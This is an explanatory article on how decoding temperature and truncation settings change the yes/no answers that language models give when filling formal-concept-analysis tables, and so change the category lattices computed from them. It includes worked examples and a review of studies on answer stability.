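# How decoding temperature affects the category hierarchies extracted from language models

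## What is a category hierarchy extracted from a language model, and where does temperature enter?

A category hierarchy arranges categories from general to specific, such as animal, bird and sparrow. To extract one from a large language model (a program that produces text by predicting one small piece at a time), a researcher asks the model which objects have which attributes, puts the answers in a table and computes the categories from it using formal concept analysis, a method the mathematician Rudolf Wille introduced in 1981. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a number called the temperature controls how random the choice is. Changing the temperature can therefore change some answers in the table, and so change the categories computed from them.

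The method is older than language models. In *Learning Concept Hierarchies from Text Corpora using Formal Concept Analysis*, Cimiano, Hotho and Staab (2005) filled their tables from texts about tourism and finance, using nouns as the objects and the verbs that accompany them as the attributes. In their illustration, a hotel is bookable, while a car is bookable, rentable and driveable. The newer work uses a model's answers instead of texts.

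### From a table to a hierarchy

Four animals and four attributes are enough to show how the method works.

| | feathers | flies | lays eggs | swims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sparrow | × | × | × | |
| penguin | × | | × | × |
| bat | | × | | |
| trout | | | × | × |

In formal concept analysis, such a table is called a formal context. Its rows are objects, its columns are attributes, and each of its sixteen cells is filled if the object has the attribute and blank if it doesn't.

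A category here is a formal concept, which pairs a set of objects, called its extent, with a set of attributes, called its intent. The intent consists of all the attributes that the objects share, and the extent consists of all the objects that have those attributes. In symbols, let A′ be the set of attributes that every object in a set A has, and let B′ be the set of objects that have every attribute in a set B. Then (A, B) is a formal concept when A′ = B and B′ = A.

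The trout alone does not make a concept. It lays eggs and swims, but so does the penguin, so the narrowest concept that contains the trout has both animals in it. The sparrow does get a concept to itself, since no other animal in the table has all three of its attributes. Working through every combination gives eight concepts:

| Extent | Intent |
|---|---|
| sparrow, penguin, bat, trout | (none) |
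| sparrow, penguin, trout | lays eggs |
| sparrow, bat | flies |
| sparrow, penguin | feathers, lays eggs |
| penguin, trout | lays eggs, swims |
| sparrow | feathers, flies, lays eggs |
| penguin | feathers, lays eggs, swims |
| (none) | feathers, flies, lays eggs, swims |

One concept lies below another when its extent is part of the other's extent. Ordered this way, the eight concepts form the concept lattice, which is the category hierarchy. A concept can have several parents. For example, the sparrow's concept lies below both the feathered egg-layers and the fliers. In a concept lattice, any group of concepts has one largest concept below all of them and one smallest concept above them all. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) includes this property in its summary of the theory. For the feathered egg-layers and the swimming egg-layers, the largest concept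 below both is the penguin's, and the smallest above both is egg-layers in general.

Few of these categories have names. English has no word for the category of the penguin and the trout, though it has "bird" for the sparrow and the penguin. *From Tokens to Lattices* (Xiong and Staab, 2025) gives the example of birds that swim and hunt, which can form a formal concept even though no common word covers them. So a category in an extracted hierarchy isn't likely to be an error just because it has no name.

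We can also read rules, called implications, from the table. An implication holds when every object with one set of attributes also has another set. Here, "feathers implies lays eggs" and "swims implies lays eggs" both hold. So does "flies and lays eggs implies feathers", because the sparrow is the only flying egg-layer in the table. These three rules determine the whole hierarchy, because exactly eight of the sixteen possible sets of attributes satisfy all three, and those eight are the intents listed above. The rules hold for this table but need not hold for all animals. Adding a row for the dolphin would refute the second rule, and adding one for the butterfly would refute the third.

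### Two ways of filling the table

In yes/no elicitation, the researcher asks the model a separate question for every cell, such as "Does a penguin swim?" *Verifiable Knowledge Expansion through Retrieval-Grounded Formal Concept Analysis* (Yang and Lee, 2026) uses this style to fill in a table of rare diseases and their clinical signs. The small language models it tests read retrieved passages about a disease before they answer. This style is thorough but takes many questions. One test in the paper, with 122 diseases and 160 signs, required 19,520.

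Listing elicitation asks one open question per object, such as "List the features of a penguin", and fills only the cells that the answer mentions. Listing and yes/no questions can give very different tables. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) reports both for the same 30 concepts and 580 features, using OpenAI's early model GPT-3. Five listings per concept filled 786 of the 17,400 cells (under 5 per cent), and yes/no questions about every cell then raised the number to 7,845 (45 per cent).

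Some of those extra fills may be wrong, but omission seems to account for much of the gap, because people leave out just as much when they make lists. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts*, started from lists that people had typed, which averaged about 20 features per concept. One model then judged every blank and a second rechecked each "true", which raised the average to about 700. They acknowledge that false positives explain part of the increase, but their procedure separated true pairs from false ones well where human raters had been unanimous.

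A blank in a listing therefore means only that the feature was not mentioned. If a model lists "feathers, swims, lives in the cold" for the penguin, the cell for eggs stays blank, although the model might well have answered "yes" if asked directly. Cimiano and colleagues make the same point about texts, which also leave out relevant things. These omissions matter for a hierarchy because categories need shared features. In the human lists that Suresh and colleagues collected, 78 per cent of the features belonged to only one concept each and so could not group concepts together. After the models had checked the blanks, the share was 5 per cent.

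Blanks in a yes/no table come closer to denials, but not every blank is one. Yang and Lee count unsupported or ambiguous evidence as "no", and Suresh and colleagues recorded "false" whenever a reply contained no recognisable answer. Under the second rule, a garbled reply is recorded the same way as a denial, so a temperature high enough to garble replies can add blanks that aren't denials.

### Where chance enters

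A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The temperature T divides the scores before the conversion. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work this out for four tokens with fixed scores:

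| Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

A higher temperature flattens the distribution, making unlikely tokens more probable, but it never changes how the tokens rank. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and sampling approaches it as the temperature T goes to zero. Setting T = 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software usually treats it as greedy decoding.

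Many systems also cut off the tail of the distribution. Top-p truncation, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales them to add up to one. The number of tokens it keeps depends on the temperature. With p = 0.8, the example above keeps three tokens at T = 2, two at T = 1 and only one at T = 0.5, which makes sampling equivalent to greedy decoding. Readers therefore can't tell how random the sampling was from the temperature alone if the system also used top-p.

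In yes/no elicitation, temperature affects roughly one choice per cell, between "yes" and "no". In a listing, it affects every token, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it, so one unusual word early on can change the rest of the list. A listing can also add columns to the table by including attributes that no other run would have mentioned. The steps after the table is filled in involve no randomness, so the same table always gives the same lattice.

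Answers also vary for reasons other than temperature. Hydari and Iqbal point to how servers batch requests and to small numerical differences, both of which can shift the probabilities before any token is drawn. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to collecting word ratings from models, cautions that commercial services are not fully deterministic even at T = 0. For other temperatures, it recommends running the model several times and recording the spread. When comparing temperatures, it would be wise to repeat the T = 0 runs too, since otherwise differences that come from the servers will look like effects of temperature.

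### Real by what standard?

A category that appears in a hierarchy extracted at T = 1 but not at T = 0 may or may not be an error, depending on what the hierarchy is compared against.

Using the facts of the world as the standard requires somebody's record of them, and such records contain errors. Suresh, Mukherjee and Rogers (2023), in *Semantic Feature Verification in FLAN-T5*, put 597,670 questions to Google's model FLAN-T5 and compared the answers with human ratings. Asked whether a rooster lays eggs, the model correctly answered "no", since roosters are male. The human rating was "yes", so the answer counted as a miss, and the paper cites it as a clear failure of the model. The same ratings wrongly record that a dog cannot become dirty. People also disagree with one another. In the 2025 norms of Suresh and colleagues, raters split on about 40 per cent of the pairs they judged.

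A researcher can instead use the model's greedy answers as the standard. These answers may contain many factual mistakes, but they are the natural baseline for separating the effects of sampling from errors the model makes without it.

The last candidate is the model's answer distribution at T = 1, where dividing the scores by T leaves them unchanged. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima, 2026) gives some reason to think this temperature is special. Text from the models it studied was repetitive below about T = 1, incomprehensible above it, and most like natural language near it. But the main experiments used long passages of text from a small pretrained model, so they are weak evidence that T = 1 is the right setting for a one-word answer about penguins. Unlike the other two standards, this one gives each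 cell a probability instead of a value, and each category a probability of appearing.

Whether a category is spurious depends on the standard used to judge it. For example, the four-animal table leaves "bat swims" blank, but a hypothetical model might answer "yes" to that question with probability 0.55 at T = 1 and always reproduce the other fifteen cells. Greedy decoding would fill the cell and create a new category, things that fly and swim, with the bat as its only member. This category is spurious if the standard is the four-animal table. If the standard is the greedy answers, the category is real, and a sampled table without it is wrong. If the standard is the distribution at T = 1, the category is one that appears in about 55% of sampled tables.

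A false fill is a cell that is filled in the extracted table but blank in the reference table, and a false blank is the reverse. A spurious concept is in the extracted lattice but not the reference lattice, and a hidden concept is only in the reference lattice. Turning the T = 1 distribution into a reference table requires a cut-off. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, a cut-off of one half reproduces the greedy table.

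### The missing experiment

Searches of preprints up to October 2026 found no study that varies the temperature and measures the resulting concept lattice, but they could have missed a study published only in a journal.

Published work covers either the extraction of a hierarchy from a table or the effect of temperature. Yang and Lee compute concepts and implications, but ran their main experiments at temperature 0. Xiong and Staab fill their table by applying a threshold to a model's probabilities. The closest work is *A Model Is Not Built By A Single Prompt* (2024), in which models drafted software designs consisting of classes, their attributes, and "is a" links between classes. The paper compares temperatures and settles on 0.4 for the classes and 0.8 for the links, based on agreement with reference designs. However, the models write the links directly, so the links are not derived from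 a table. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (2024) tests eleven temperatures from 0 to 1 on terms from two large biomedical catalogues. It measures how consistent and accurate the answers are, but does not build a hierarchy.

We can derive part of what is missing. The softmax formula gives the exact chance that a cell comes out filled, and the definitions above give the exact lattice for any table. But we need experiments to find the scores a real model has for real cells and whether its errors are independent, and the available experiments measure only related quantities.

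In *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026), models gave word associations, a task close to listing. Their answers generally became less typical of human answers as the temperature rose, although the largest model varied very little even at T = 2. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024), which tested word colours and judgements of similarity, found that high temperature added incoherence but no meaningful diversity. The most reassuring result comes from *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a test of factual recall with 1,094 questions. In each of four models, the share of complete answers changed by at most 0.46 percentage points between T = 0 and T = 1. More individual answers could have changed, however, because answers that turn from right to wrong offset those that turn from wrong to right, and a lattice depends on which cells changed.

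## How does temperature change whether one cell is filled?

A cell is simplest to analyse when it depends on a single token, "yes" or "no", because one number then fully determines the effect of temperature. Real extractions differ from this case when the model produces some other token, the software discards tokens before sampling, the model reasons before answering, or the model writes a list.

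### One-token answers

Suppose that the reply to "Does a penguin swim?" is one token, and that only "yes" and "no" are possible. If the model gives them the scores s₁ and s₂, the softmax formula becomes

P(yes) = exp(s₁ / T) / (exp(s₁ / T) + exp(s₂ / T))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(s₁ / T) leaves only the difference between the scores:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T)), where d = s₁ − s₂

The difference d is the cell's margin. It is positive if the model leans towards "yes" and negative if it leans towards "no". For three margins, the chance of "yes" is:

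| Margin d | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.38 |

Every row moves towards one half as the temperature rises, but no row crosses it. The more frequent answer is therefore the greedy answer at every finite temperature. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses the same fact to compare models with their compressed copies. The places where a model and its copy give different greedy answers do not depend on T.

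A single draw goes against the greedy answer with probability 1 / (1 + exp(|d| / T)). This exceeds 5 per cent when the margin d is within about 2.9 × T of zero, which is roughly −1.5 to 1.5 at T = 0.5 and −5.9 to 5.9 at T = 2. Cells with margins near zero therefore flip first, and cells with wider margins follow as the temperature rises.

Answers for the cells with the smallest margins are nearly random even at low temperatures, so raising the temperature further hardly affects them. Between T = 0.5 and T = 2, the chance of a flip rises from 0.40 to 0.48 for the cell with d = 0.2, but from 0.02 to 0.27 for the cell with d = 2. Most of the extra flips at high temperature come from answers the model was fairly sure of. Some of those flips will correct errors, since a model can favour a false answer by a wide margin.

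Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested a setup close to this simple case. Models chose between two letters, and in one condition they replied with the letter alone. Foster varied the temperature from 0.25 upwards with top-p switched off. At higher temperatures, the models chose each letter closer to half the time on each prompt, as the formula implies.

Some margins were too wide for temperature to matter. One of Foster's tasks was to choose one letter with a stated probability, such as 1/4, and otherwise choose the other. When the two probabilities were unequal, Google's Gemma 4 picked the more probable letter in all 23,040 of its immediate replies across six temperatures, including all 3,840 at the highest, T = 1.5. If every prompt had a margin of 10, the formula would give about five exceptions at T = 1.5, so typical margins were probably wider than that.

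The margin also depends on the wording of the question. In a game where the payoffs gave no reason to prefer either letter, Gemma 4 chose the letter listed first at least 97 per cent of the time when answering immediately at T = 1. Pooling the two orders gives each letter a share of one half, which looks like random choice even though each prompt had a nearly fixed answer. "Answer yes or no" and "answer no or yes" could likewise give the same cell different margins, and sampling from only one of these prompts would not reveal the difference, however many samples were drawn.

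### A straight-line test

The log-odds of "yes" are the logarithm of the chance of "yes" divided by the chance of "no". In the one-token case they simplify to

ln(P(yes) / P(no)) = d / T

Under the one-token account, the log-odds that a cell is filled form a straight line through the origin with slope d when plotted against 1/T. A cell with d = 2 has log-odds of 4, 2 and 1 at T = 0.5, 1 and 2. A researcher can therefore check whether the account holds for a cell by asking the same question many times at several temperatures.

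The test works best on cells with fairly small margins. At T = 0.5, the model answers "no" less than 2 per cent of the time for the cell with d = 2, so about one in six batches of 100 replies would lack a "no", and the log-odds would be undefined. Each question also needs its own plot, because an average over cells with different margins doesn't follow such a line. Foster's design, with 40 readable replies to every version of a prompt at each temperature, produces the right sort of data, though 40 is rather few for wide margins.

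If a cell passes, multiplying the log-odds at any temperature by that temperature gives back the margin. This partly answers an objection in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024). The paper argues that the frequency of an answer can hardly show how confident a model is, because the frequency depends on a temperature that the user chose. The frequency does depend on it, but in the one-token case the margin does not. (Whether a margin deserves to be called confidence is a separate question.)

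A straight line can also miss the origin when one answer has several spellings, such as "Yes" and "yes", which are different tokens. Suppose each of these has probability 0.3 at T = 1, and "no" has 0.4. Greedy decoding picks "no", the most probable token, but 60 per cent of replies sampled at T = 1 mean yes. The majority switches from "no" to "yes" as T rises past about 0.42. At very high temperatures, the share of "yes" approaches two thirds because two of the three tokens mean yes.

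Even for one-token replies, the majority answer is certain to match the greedy one only if each answer has just one possible token. Researchers who can see the probabilities can add up those of an answer's different spellings. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024), a study of how models simulate coin flips, did this for all the tokens that mean heads.

### Replies that are neither "yes" nor "no"

A model's vocabulary contains many thousands of other tokens, and a higher temperature makes nearly all of them more probable. An equivalent form of the temperature formula makes the effect easier to calculate. It raises each probability at T = 1 to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) uses this form for an artificial language.

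Suppose that at T = 1 "yes" has probability 0.60, "no" has 0.39, and the remaining 0.01 is spread evenly over 1,000 other tokens. At T = 2 the power is one half, so we take square roots, and "yes" becomes 0.775 and "no" becomes 0.624. Each of the other tokens goes from 0.00001 to 0.00316, so together they come to 3.16. After rescaling, these other tokens account for 69 per cent of replies.

| | yes | no | neither |
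|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| T = 1.5 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| T = 2 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.69 |

The chance that the cell is filled now depends on how the researcher handles unreadable replies. If the researcher discards them and asks again, as Foster did, "yes" makes up 55 per cent of the readable replies at T = 2. This matches the margin formula exactly, because the other tokens don't affect the ratio of "yes" to "no". If the researcher records unreadable replies as blanks, the chance of filling the cell falls to 17 per cent. As the temperature rises further, asking again moves every cell towards an even chance of being filled, while recording blanks empties the table.

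Foster's results show where this begins for one-letter answers. The table gives the percentage of readable replies in the game. Foster stopped raising the temperature for a model once fewer than 95 per cent of the replies in a first batch were readable.

| | T = 1 | T = 1.25 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 98.1 | 89.7 | not run | not run |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.6 | 97.0 | 85.4 | not run |
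| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 87.0 |

Unreadable replies are a small problem in all three models at T = 1. Above that, the safe range depends on the model, so a temperature that works for one may leave some of another's cells unfilled. About half of Gemma 4's unreadable replies at T = 2 ran on until they hit the 256-token limit. Even a one-letter answer needs another token to end the reply, and temperature affects that token too.

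Longer replies start to fail at lower temperatures. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) tested thirteen models on questions that they answered step by step. On a multiple-choice test, six of them lost between 17 and 38 percentage points of accuracy between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3. In those six, the share of replies that hit the length limit or never stated an answer rose by 26 to 78 points, while the share of stated but wrong answers did not rise. Reply length probably explains much of this. If each token had a one in a thousand chance of derailing the text, about a third of replies would go wrong within 398 tokens, the median length on this test at T = 0.7.

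Garbled replies can also fill cells. On a second test, with numerical answers, La Rosa's grading program fell back on the last number in the reply, so incoherent text usually counted as a wrong answer instead of a missing one. A program that searches a garbled reply for the word "yes" would make the same kind of mistake by filling cells that a stricter program would leave blank.

### When top-p stops a cell from flipping

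When a cell has only two possible tokens, top-p truncation discards the less probable one if the other has a probability of at least p, and the cell then cannot flip. Otherwise, it keeps both tokens, and the chance of a flip is the same as without truncation.

When the software applies the temperature before truncating, a cell with a positive margin d stays frozen for as long as

T ≤ d / ln(p / (1 − p))

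With top-p sampling at p = 0.9, a cell with a margin of |d| = 2 can't flip until about T = 0.91, where its flip chance jumps from zero to 10 per cent. No two-token cell can have a flip chance between zero and 1 − p, so top-p may explain a complete absence of rare flips. Frozen cells also fail the straight-line test, because their log-odds are infinite.

At high temperatures, it matters a great deal whether a program applies temperature or truncation first. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three widely used programs for running models (HuggingFace, vLLM and SGLang) apply temperature first, while a fourth, llama.cpp, truncates first by default. If truncation comes first, it uses the probabilities at T = 1, so it keeps the same tokens at every temperature. With p = 0.9, a cell whose leading answer has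 probability 0.9 or more at T = 1 will then never flip.

In the example with 1,000 other tokens, truncating before applying the temperature keeps only "yes" and "no", which together have probability 0.99, so every reply stays readable at T = 2. Applying the temperature first flattens the distribution before truncation. Top-p then keeps 856 of the 1,000 other tokens to reach a total probability of 0.9, and 66 per cent of replies are still unreadable. Roush and colleagues measured the same effect in long generated texts, where the median number of tokens that top-p kept at each step rose from 2 at T = 1 to about 90,000 at T = 2.

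Two researchers could therefore both report "T = 2, top-p 0.9" and get very different tables from the same model. The order matters much less at ordinary temperatures. In La Rosa's main set of models, reversing it changed accuracy by at most 4 points at T = 0.7 and T = 1.

Some newer sampling rules can make temperature almost irrelevant. *Top-nσ* (2024) keeps the tokens whose scores lie within a set number of standard deviations of the best score. Temperature scales the distances between scores and their standard deviation by the same factor, so the rule keeps the same tokens at every temperature. Roush and colleagues found that the median number of tokens it kept was one, even at T = 2. An extraction with this rule could therefore use a high temperature and still produce a table close to the one from greedy decoding.

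### When the model reasons before it answers

Many models write out some reasoning before they answer. The chance of "yes" is then a sum over all the lines of reasoning the model might write, as Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, set out:

P(yes) = Σ P(path) × P(yes | path)

Temperature changes both factors in each term, so it affects which path the model takes and which answer it gives at the end. This can reverse the majority answer.

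A model asked whether penguins fly might take one of two paths to an answer. Path A starts from the fact that penguins are birds, and path B starts from the shape of their wings. In this example, at T = 1, the model takes path A with probability 0.6 and then outputs "yes" with probability 0.55. It takes path B with probability 0.4 and then outputs "yes" with probability 0.05. For simplicity, the choice of path is a single token.

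Greedy decoding takes path A (0.6 vs. 0.4) and then outputs "yes" (0.55 vs. 0.45). But at T = 1, the total probability of "yes" is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.35, so most sampled replies are "no".

| | Chance of path A | Chance of "yes" | Log-odds of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.42 | −0.34 |
| T = 1 | 0.60 | 0.35 | −0.62 |
| T = 2 | 0.55 | 0.37 | −0.52 |

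As temperature rises, the majority answer changes from "yes" to "no" at about T = 0.33. At lower temperatures the model seldom takes path B, so the high probability of "no" on that path has little effect. The log-odds change sign and then turn back towards zero. A line through the origin cannot do this, so the straight-line test would detect this cell. Because the majority answer can change in this way, Samanta and colleagues define it separately for each temperature.

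The reversal occurs because temperature acts on one token at a time. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that lowering the temperature is not the same as making the most probable complete replies more probable. In the two-path example, the most probable complete reply at T = 1 is path B followed by "no", with probability 0.38. Path A followed by "yes" has a probability of only 0.33, but greedy decoding chooses it because path A is more probable at the first step. A low temperature favours steps that are probable when they are taken, even if the probability is then split among several continuations.

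Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, say that choosing a different temperature effectively means using a different language model. This seems too strong for one-token answers, since a single margin describes the cell at every temperature. But it is fair for a model that reasons before answering, because its majority answer can reverse between two temperatures.

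Foster's experiments on real models, mostly at T = 1, suggest that reasoning often makes answers steadier. In the task with stated probabilities, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning chose the less probable letter in 1,450 of 3,840 immediate answers, but in only 46 of 3,840 after reasoning. If most reasoning paths lead to the same answer, the path the model takes has little effect on the answer it gives.

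The paths also diverged in some cases. Foster read twenty replies by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 from one role in the game, picking ten for each choice. In all twenty, the model worked out an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. In ten, it chose the option with more weight in the equilibrium, and in the rest it broke the tie by the players' joint earnings and chose the other option. The final choice depended on which consideration came up late in the reasoning, much as in the two-path example. Because Foster selected equal numbers of each choice, the sample doesn't show how common each path was. Questions about penguins may also have fewer defensible answers than a strategic game.

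### Listings

With yes/no questions, greedy decoding gives an answer for every cell. If the researcher instead asks the model to list each object's attributes, greedy decoding returns the same list every time, apart from server effects, so any cell the list leaves blank stays blank. Sampling can fill that cell, but it also adds false attributes.

A simplified example shows how the two effects compare. Suppose each reply names just one attribute of the penguin, and that at T = 1 the probabilities are 0.50 for "has feathers", 0.30 for "swims", 0.15 for "lays eggs" and 0.05 for "flies", which is false. The researcher collects ten replies and fills every cell that at least one of them mentions. The chances of filling the last two cells are:

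| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| lays eggs (true) | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| flies (false) | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.72 |

Greedy decoding would mention only feathers. Raising T from 0.5 to 1 makes the true attribute, eggs, much more likely to appear, but it also multiplies the chance of the false one, flying, by six. Raising T from 1 to 2 adds 10 percentage points for eggs and 32 for flying. Changing the temperature cannot separate true from false among the attributes that the model seldom mentions, because temperature acts only on their probabilities. A voting rule that requires more than one mention would remove some false fills, but also some true ones.

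In a real list, one unlikely choice can cause several false fills in the same row, because a model that has written "flies" may be more likely to add "migrates" or "nests in trees". The greedy list may also leave out attributes that appear most often in sampled lists, for the same reason that the greedy answer could be in the minority in the two-path example.

There is little direct evidence on how much lists vary. The closest comes from *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, in which models wrote sequences of 20 coin flips. At temperatures up to 0.6, every sequence from Meta's Llama 3 began with heads, tails, heads, heads, and that opening was still dominant at T = 1.5. If attribute lists behave the same way, repeated sampling would keep returning the same first few attributes, and most new ones would appear later in the list. But attribute lists may well vary more, because they can continue in hundreds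 of ways, while a coin flip has only two outcomes.

The repetition that Nakaishi and colleagues observed in a small pretrained model could also affect lists generated at low temperatures. Repeated items take up space in a list without filling new cells. Models trained to follow instructions may repeat themselves less, particularly in short lists.

At high temperatures, the format of a long list can break down before its content does. Roush and colleagues tested models on long structured outputs, such as turning a web page into a table, and graded the results with fixed rules. At T = 1.5, models using top-p scored 13 per cent, while models using top-nσ scored 29 per cent, the same as at T = 1. A researcher who asks for a whole row or table in one reply could therefore lose many cells at a temperature where separate yes/no questions would still get readable answers.

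## How much do answers to factual questions change with temperature in practice?

Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 barely changes the average accuracy of most recent models, but it changes many of the individual answers that a hierarchy depends on.

### Average accuracy

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model specialised in forecasting news events on 296 questions with short answers, such as the name of a court or a stadium. The model answered each question ten times at each of ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. It reasoned before answering and usually had news articles to read, so the test did not measure memory alone.

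Accuracy stayed at about 37 per cent up to T = 1.6 and fell to 33 per cent at T = 2, where the software could not extract an answer from 8 per cent of replies. Agreement between the replies fell much earlier. On average, 66 per cent of the replies to a question gave its most common answer at T = 0.2, but only 30 per cent did at T = 2. The model's stated confidence stayed near 50 per cent throughout, even as its replies disagreed more.

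The figure of 30 per cent for average agreement at T = 2 is probably too low, because accuracy was 33 per cent and agreement cannot be lower than accuracy. Correct replies to a question all give the same answer, so they cannot outnumber the replies that give the most common answer. The most likely explanation is that the grouping of answers sometimes treated two wordings of one answer as different. If so, part of the fall in agreement was only a change in wording, which would not matter for yes/no cells.

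*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) compared temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 on 1,200 questions about Wikipedia excerpts. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 69.7 per cent at T = 0 to 69.4 at T = 0.5 and 68.8 at T = 1, and Qwen3.5-27B's fell from 91.7 to 91.6 and 91.0. Both models also lost about one point on versions of the questions with invented names and numbers. The excerpt was in the prompt, so the result applies best to extractions like Yang and Lee's, in which the model reads a passage before it fills a cell. A third of the questions asked for something the excerpt did not contain, which resembles asking about a cell that should stay blank. The temperature results do not separate these questions from the rest.

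*Blind Men and the Elephant* tested recall without giving the models any documents. Each question has two accepted answers because reputable sources disagree (Mother Teresa's birthday, for example, is 26 or 27 August 1910), and the prompt asked for every value the model could recall, so the task is closer to listing than to yes/no elicitation. Between T = 0 and T = 1, the share of complete answers changed little, and the share of failed answers changed by at most 1.4 percentage points. The failure share was slightly lower at T = 0 in three of the four models and slightly higher in Gemma 4 31B.

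### How many answers change

The paper does not report how many individual answers changed, but we can work out a minimum from its statistics. Gemma 4 31B gave complete answers to 124 of the 1,094 questions at T = 0 and 129 at T = 1. The paper compares the two temperatures with an exact McNemar test. This test uses only the questions whose result changed, and gives the probability that chance alone would split them at least as unevenly between gains and losses.

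If only five questions had changed, all in the same direction, that probability would be 0.06. The paper reports at least 0.53 for every model. With a difference of five, a probability that high requires at least 41 changes, 23 in one direction and 18 in the other. So at least 4 per cent of the questions changed, about eight times the difference in the totals. The true number could be much higher, and it would not include answers that changed from partly right to wrong. Some of the answers that changed might also have changed between two runs at the same temperature.

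In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) gave models a general-knowledge test with four choices per question, ten times at each of three temperatures. The models had to begin with the letter of their choice, and the software usually stopped them after three tokens, so the setup was close to the one-token case. In the table, a question is steady if the model chose the same letter at least nine times out of ten. All figures are percentages, with T = 0.3 before the arrow and T = 1 after it.

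| | Average accuracy | Most common answer correct | Steady questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 48.5 → 46.5 | 49 → 49 | 74 → 34 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 64.5 → 61.6 | 65 → 64 | 79 → 50 |
| Llama 3 8B (base) | 59.0 → 42.8 | 61 → 57 | 53 → 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 82.6 → 82.3 | 83 → 83 | 96 → 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5 → 80.5 | 81 → 80 | 98 → 94 |

DeepSeek's accuracy fell by only two points, but its share of steady questions fell by 40 points. Accuracy can stay almost the same from run to run while the answers change. Across the ten runs of Llama 3 8B Instruct at T = 1, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.3 percentage points, although half of the questions were not steady. Over a large set of questions, the answers that become correct nearly offset those that become incorrect in every run.

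Nine out of ten is a strict standard. By the margin formula, a yes/no cell with a margin of 2 would meet it 99 per cent of the time at T = 0.5 but only 66 per cent of the time at T = 1, even though its most common answer would almost always be the same at both temperatures.

The middle column fits this. Temperature hardly changed how often the most common answer was correct, as we would expect if it leaves the ranking of the four letters alone. The base version of Llama 3 8B is a partial exception, perhaps because ten replies are too few to identify the leading answer when several are nearly equal. (Pinhanez and colleagues also counted a tie as correct if the right answer was among the leaders, which flatters all the figures a little.)

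Errors became less consistent at higher temperatures but did not go away. Llama 3 8B Instruct consistently gave the same wrong answer to 22 per cent of the questions at T = 0.3, but to only 7 per cent at T = 1. Its most common answer was still wrong for about 36 per cent of the questions at both temperatures. In a table, a higher temperature would similarly make a false fill appear in most runs rather than every run.

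Answers from the two large models in the table were far steadier than those from the small ones. Pinhanez and colleagues caution that large models are more likely to have been trained on the test questions, which could make their answers unusually steady. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer small models may be steadier.

### When accuracy falls

In *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) found that accuracy fell steadily as temperature rose. They tested five models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-4o-mini, on three sets of factual questions without supporting documents. The small Llama models lost over 60 per cent of their accuracy in some cases, while GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 2.5 14B were less affected.

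However, this result follows partly from how they chose the questions. For each model and question set, they kept 1,000 questions that the model had answered correctly at T = 0, then asked each one ten times at temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. Accuracy therefore started at 100 per cent and could not rise.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes/no questions. It favours the correct answer by a logit margin of 2 on half of them, and the wrong answer by the same margin on the other half. Going from greedy decoding to T = 2 lowers its accuracy on the first half from 100 to 73 per cent and raises it on the second half from 0 to 27 per cent. Overall accuracy is 50 per cent at every temperature, but a study that kept only the first half would report a loss of 27 points.

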